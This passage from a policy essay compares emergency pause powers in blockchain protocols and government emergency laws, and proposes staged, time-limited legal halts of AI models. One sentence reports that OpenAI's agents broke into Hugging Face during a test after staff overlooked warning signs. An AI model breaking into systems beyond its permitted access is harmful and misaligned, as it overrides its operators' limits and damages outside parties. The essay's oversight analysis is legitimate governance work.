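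The Binance case was similar. On 1 December a court in Abu Dhabi approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen funds to surrender them. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among the organisations affected. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a token-holder vote on returning the money reached its minimum turnout that month. Court orders are not abuse, and these concerned stolen property. But the critics are right that the power attracts demands, because a court has little reason to give such an order to a DAO that cannot move anyone's money.

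Some freezes are for reasons other than theft. In January 2026 Tether blocked $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze up to then. Elem and Talmon also list a freeze against an investor, Justin Sun, whose tokens in a project called WLFI were worth about $107 million.

Defenders reply that a narrow, visible power is better than a huge loss. In the debate on Lido's new design, *CircuitBreaker*, one contributor said a decentralised protocol can justify a central brake "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond". In a small sample, Elem and Talmon found that narrower measures, aimed at single accounts or functions, contained attacks about as well as those that stopped a whole protocol or network (44 against 40 percent on average), and slightly faster.

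Some guardians also give up their powers. After the Balancer attack, seven holders of emergency keys at StakeWise, another protocol for earning rewards on ether, recovered $20.7 million. They destroyed the thief's tokens and issued replacements to an account the DAO controlled. The team then started a vote to abolish their power to do this.

The two sides are partly talking about different powers. The critics' argument is strong against a council that can rewrite the software and take money from any account, but weak against a committee that can only pause a contract once for a few weeks. Most protocols could have such a committee without giving anyone the broader powers, although they would then recover less stolen money. Arbitrum's token holders could vote to narrow their council's powers, and the critics have asked for published criteria since April.

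### What would carry over to AI

A smart contract can make it impossible for a committee to extend a pause. Most limits on AI halts depend on laws, contracts and company policies, which people can break or reinterpret. An AI company could program its controls so that certain staff can only pause a model, and only for two hours. But whoever maintains that program can change it, much as Arbitrum's council can change that protocol's code. If anyone builds chips that need a licence to operate, those chips would come closer to enforcing limits automatically.

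AI halts are also much harder to see. Anyone can look up when Arbitrum's council moved the ether, how much it took and which transactions it used, so outsiders could criticise the action within hours. Anthropic kept two delays in its own work secret for months in 2026, and a halt that a company accepts under pressure may never become public. An AI regulator could use the law to make halts more like Arbitrum's in this respect, with a public register that records each halt, who holds the power behind it and when it will end, as soon as it begins, though the register would not reveal threats that succeed without a halt.

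Blockchain guardians also have clearer evidence to act on than AI guardians would. Missing money shows up on a public ledger, and KelpDAO's committee could recognise a theft within 46 minutes. Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff saw signs of trouble but decided that they did not need to stop the test. AI guardians would therefore probably act more slowly than blockchain guardians with the same powers, and be wrong more often.

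Maker's experience is a reason not to make halts expensive for the people who order them. If an independent evaluator had to pay a large deposit to pause an AI model, a cautious nonprofit might not act, while a rival company with more to gain might pay. Lido's penalty, which is losing the right to pause the same system again, is better suited to AI. Honest holders lose little, but a holder who wants to harass a company can do so only once. Someone else would then need to be able to pause the system, in case a real emergency followed a false one.

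Lido's method for choosing the length of a pause would also work for AI, because it starts from the time a proper decision takes. If a court or review board needs three days to examine a halt and the holders need one day to prepare the case, the pause should last about four days. A 21-day pause is tolerable for people waiting to withdraw savings, but far too long for a hospital that relies on an AI model. Regulators who want short halts therefore need reviewers who can decide quickly.

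In the Sonic failure, the thief had another way to authorise payments. Similarly, an AI agent may have given other programs permission to act before anyone halts it, so whoever halts it would also have to cancel its passwords, scheduled tasks and standing payment orders.

Drills need the least adaptation for AI. Companies could regularly check that the people authorized to halt a system are reachable, have working credentials and can halt it within a set time. Anyone who missed a drill would lose that authority to a deputy, so that someone could always stop the system.

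## How emergency powers outlast emergencies, and what keeps them temporary

A Lido committee's pause is ended by software on a fixed day, but governments usually decide for themselves when an emergency is over. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions have emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016. A declaration gives a government extra powers on the understanding that it will give them back.

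### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy with a 5 percent chance of eroding in a normal year would have about an 8 percent chance during an emergency. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), argues that emergencies suit leaders who want to weaken democratic institutions, because these leaders can bypass the usual checks while appearing to respect the constitution.

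The figure does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker. Suppose emergencies had no effect, but one government in ten wanted to weaken democracy. Democracy erodes under those governments 20 percent of the time, and they declare emergencies 30 percent of the time. For all other governments, the rates are 3 percent and 10 percent. Democracy would then erode in 7.3 percent of emergencies and 4.4 percent of other cases, only because governments that want to weaken democracy declare emergencies more often.

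Researchers can adjust for conditions they can measure, but they cannot measure a leader's private intentions. An economic crisis could also damage democracy by itself, and *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during such a crisis.

Natural disasters avoid part of this problem, since no government can cause an earthquake. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. These findings are better evidence that the powers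 themselves do harm, but countries choose their constitutions, and a badly governed country may both give its leaders more power and prepare poorly for disasters.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that, after terrorist attacks, a growing security apparatus and populist politics do more damage to democracy than emergency powers. Leaders can also gain similar powers without declaring an emergency, and studies that count only declared emergencies miss such cases. For example, the Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi as amounting to "undeclared rule by executive decree".

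An official who can only halt AI systems cannot jail opponents or postpone an election, so the 59 percent figure does not apply to that power. The finding about ease of use is more relevant, because most proposals for halting AI are designed to make halts quick and easy to order.

### Internet shutdowns

Many governments already order private network companies to cut or slow the internet access their citizens depend on, much as an official might order a cloud provider to stop an AI model. When protests broke out in Tripoli, Libya's capital, in May 2025, six major carriers implemented the government's shutdown.

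*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the campaign group Access Now, counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 125 took place during conflict, 64 during protests or political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during school exams. Some shutdowns fall into more than one group.

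Outside India, where the law requires governments to publish shutdown orders, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests. When they gave a reason, they usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. In Togo, after protests against a new constitution, the authorities slowed the internet until it was practically useless from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September.

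The exam shutdowns show that when governments can easily cut off the internet, they can end up doing so for minor reasons. Iraq cut off access nationwide 36 times between May and September 2025 to stop pupils cheating. Sudan cut off mobile internet for the same reason in July, during a civil war. Shutdowns can also persist. Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 of them, in 33 countries, continued into 2026.

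Access Now opposes all shutdowns and counts them broadly, including blocks on single apps and airstrikes on telecommunications equipment. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*, a separate tracker, recorded only 96 in 14 countries between January 2025 and early 2026. Neither count shows how many shutdowns prevented violence, which would be very hard to measure. But the political pattern is hard to explain by safety alone. The same governments could be tempted, for the same reasons, to shut down a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics.

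Democracies impose internet shutdowns too. Myanmar, under military rule, had the most in 2025, with 95, but India came second with 65. Publishing the orders evidently did not make Indian officials reluctant to issue them.

### Why 51 US emergencies are still in force

In 1973, a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set limits on new ones. The president would have to announce each emergency publicly, and it would lapse after a year by default, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

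The yearly deadline failed to keep emergencies temporary because the president can renew one alone by publishing a notice. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports one renewal in September. The oldest emergency still in force, over Iran, dates from November 1979.

Until 1983, Congress could end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. That year, in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress now has to pass a law to end an emergency, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president with 34 loyal senators out of 100 can therefore keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds requirement "effectively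 insurmountable".

Congress voted twice to end the emergency Donald Trump declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. A resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed it.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026 and shows how little the deadlines have mattered. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but the president had declared a new one a year earlier that protected the same property. In 2014 an order removed the substantive provisions of an emergency over Iraq but left the emergency in place, and the president renewed it again in May 2026. An emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late,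 but the president still renewed it.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 51 emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, groups and individuals, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. Congress is sometimes at fault too. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies to keep export controls going after Congress had let the underlying statute lapse. The Commerce Department used the same branch of law to halt two Anthropic models in June 2026.

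Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019, apart from sanctions. Outside sanctions, presidents had declared five emergencies under the Act, all in response to sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. Presidents were restraining themselves voluntarily, and the law could do little once one of them stopped. Diamond calculates that Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside sanctions law in the first year of his second term as any predecessor this century did in an entire presidency. Agencies used his "energy emergency" to keep coal plants open while the administration obstructed wind power, which makes little sense if the country is short of energy.

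### Who has to act to keep a halt going?

Most reformers want emergency declarations to expire unless Congress approves them. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, supports a limit of 10 to 14 days, after which Congress would have to pass a law to continue the emergency. EconoTimes reports that the Brennan Center proposes 30 days. *Chadha* is no obstacle to either plan, because Congress could let a declaration expire without having to overrule the president.

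Automatic expiry limits an emergency power only if someone other than the person using the power must approve its renewal. The limit also has to cover replacement orders, or a president could declare a nearly identical emergency each time the last one expired. For AI, a second order to halt a system based on the same facts should count as an extension of the first.

A simple majority to extend an emergency may still be too easy to get. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would require 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

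Suppose the governing party has 55 of 100 seats and always supports the government. If renewing an emergency takes a simple majority, the party can renew it forever. If renewal takes 60 percent of the votes, the party needs five of the 45 opposition members, and if it takes 80 percent, the party needs 25, which is more than half of them. Opposition members have good reason to fear emergency powers, so 25 of them will probably agree only if the danger is obvious.

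South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. An emergency lasts 21 days, a majority can extend it for up to three months, and later extensions need 60 percent. But when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead relied on a disaster statute that let a minister extend the measures month by month without a vote in parliament, and they lasted two years. Strict limits on one power encourage officials to look for another, so a law on AI halts would also have to close off the alternatives. In the United States, an ordinary statute also cannot bind a later Congress, so a simple majority could extend the halt by passing a new law, provided the president signed it.

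Governments may also ignore the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. The extra approval may tempt governments to skip it, or the pattern may arise simply because governments can only break this rule where the constitution contains it. They also found more unlawful emergencies after political turmoil, when the government's own position was at stake, than after natural disasters.

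A separate restart authority would also help because officials who ordered a halt may be reluctant to end it if doing so could look like admitting a mistake. Another body, with its own technical staff, could decide whether the company had repaired the system. The original National Emergencies Act similarly let the president declare emergencies and Congress end them. The restart body would be an obvious target for the company's lobbyists, so it would need protection from the company as well as from the government.

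Courts can also keep emergency powers temporary if they rule quickly enough. Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits in April 2025 to impose tariffs, and the Supreme Court ruled more than ten months later that the law he had used did not authorise them. He renewed the emergency itself a month after the ruling. In 2025, a West African regional court ruled that Senegal had acted unlawfully by cutting internet access in 2023. Rulings this slow may deter later abuses, but they come too late to end a halt to AI systems.

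A law could give judges a deadline of several days, but they would also need to be willing to question the government's evidence. US courts often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question that they should not review. Diamond wants judges to hold hearings, demand documents and look for pretexts when an administration has repeatedly misused its powers.

Published reasons make that review possible. Trump extended the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation, so critics had no new reasons to examine. Officials who halt an AI model can publish the standard it failed to meet even when some of the evidence has to stay secret, as it did in June.

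### A halt in three stages

Suppose a law combined several of these remedies. One official could halt an AI model for 72 hours, and a five-member panel could then continue the halt for 30 days. After that, a 100-member legislature could extend it two months at a time, but only by the rising majorities Ackerman proposes.

| Days since the halt began | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end the halt |
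|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | One official's decision | The same official's |
| 4 to 33 | 3 of 5 panel members | 3 |
| 34 to 93 | 51 of 100 legislators | 50 |
| 94 to 153 | 60 | 41 |
| 154 to 213 | 70 | 31 |
| 214 onwards | 80 | 21 |

Suppose the official and the panel members are as fallible as the five holders in the earlier example, who each voted to halt in 80 percent of emergencies and 5 percent of other cases. The panel would then end nearly all of the official's wrongful halts, so only about 6 in 100,000 non-emergency decisions would lead to a halt longer than three days. It would also end about 6 percent of the necessary halts too early.

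These numbers depend on the panel judging independently. It would therefore need its own experts and a chance to hear the company's side within the 72 hours, and different bodies should appoint its members.

### What the threat of a halt is worth

Time limits also reduce what an official can demand in return for not ordering a halt. Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day. A three-day halt could cost the company at most about $550 million in revenue, and a nineteen-day halt, roughly as long as Fable 5 was offline in June, at most about $3.5 billion.

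This is an upper limit on the revenue lost during a halt, not an estimate of the actual loss. It assumes that the halt, unlike the one in June, stops every Anthropic product, that all customers stop paying at once, and that nobody makes up for the lost use later.

The ceiling still gives a sense of scale. If Anthropic thought that refusing a demand would raise the chance of a halt by 20 percentage points, it would pay up to about $110 million to avoid a three-day halt and $700 million to avoid a nineteen-day one. An official who can threaten only a 72-hour halt has less than a sixth of the leverage of one who can threaten nineteen days, though that is still a lot for one person.

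Compensation could discourage wrongful halts, but an agency that had to repay up to $185 million a day for any halt might hesitate in a real emergency. It would be better to pay only when reviewers find that there was no good cause. Ackerman similarly proposes compensating innocent people whom the state detains during an emergency. Judges may also hesitate to rule against the government if the ruling would cost taxpayers billions. A fixed, moderate payment would avoid this, and some of it could go to customers, who often have less money than the company to survive an interruption.

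Penalties need a similar restriction, because if officials risked punishment for honest mistakes, some would do what the passers-by at Davis station did and not press the button. Punishing only bad faith avoids that, but motives are hard to prove. Penalties may be most useful against threats to halt a system. A law could forbid officials to ask for anything unrelated to safety in exchange for not halting it, and require companies to report such requests. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government might still not report them.

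### When the danger lasts longer than the power

Strict time limits may end a halt while the AI system is still dangerous. In the staged example, 21 legislators out of 100 can put the model back online after seven months, and a company losing millions of dollars a day has a strong incentive to win them over. Because a model that is switched off causes no new incidents, legislators may also conclude that the danger was exaggerated and let the halt end.

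Evaluators could keep gathering evidence during a halt by testing the model in isolation and publishing their findings before each vote. A halt could also end in stages, with low-risk uses returning first, so legislators would not have to choose between a full halt and none. A company does not have to switch its model back on when an order ends, and it may prefer to wait if further harm could expose it to lawsuits.

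None of this helps if the company is reckless and the danger is real but hard to prove. Where a mistaken restart could kill a great many people, an 80 percent requirement is probably too strict, and it would be safer to cap the required majority at 60 percent. The governing party would then need only a few opposition votes, which also makes abuse easier.

Some halts last long for good reasons. Under the staged rule, the twenty-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX would have required ten legislative votes, the last seven by 80 percent. The aviation regulator needed none, because it had permanent authority to decide which aircraft are safe to fly and what repairs they need. A law on AI could use the staged rule only until a regulator had published conditions for the model's return. The model could then come back without a vote once the company met those conditions, and until then it would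 stay off under standards that also applied to the company's rivals.
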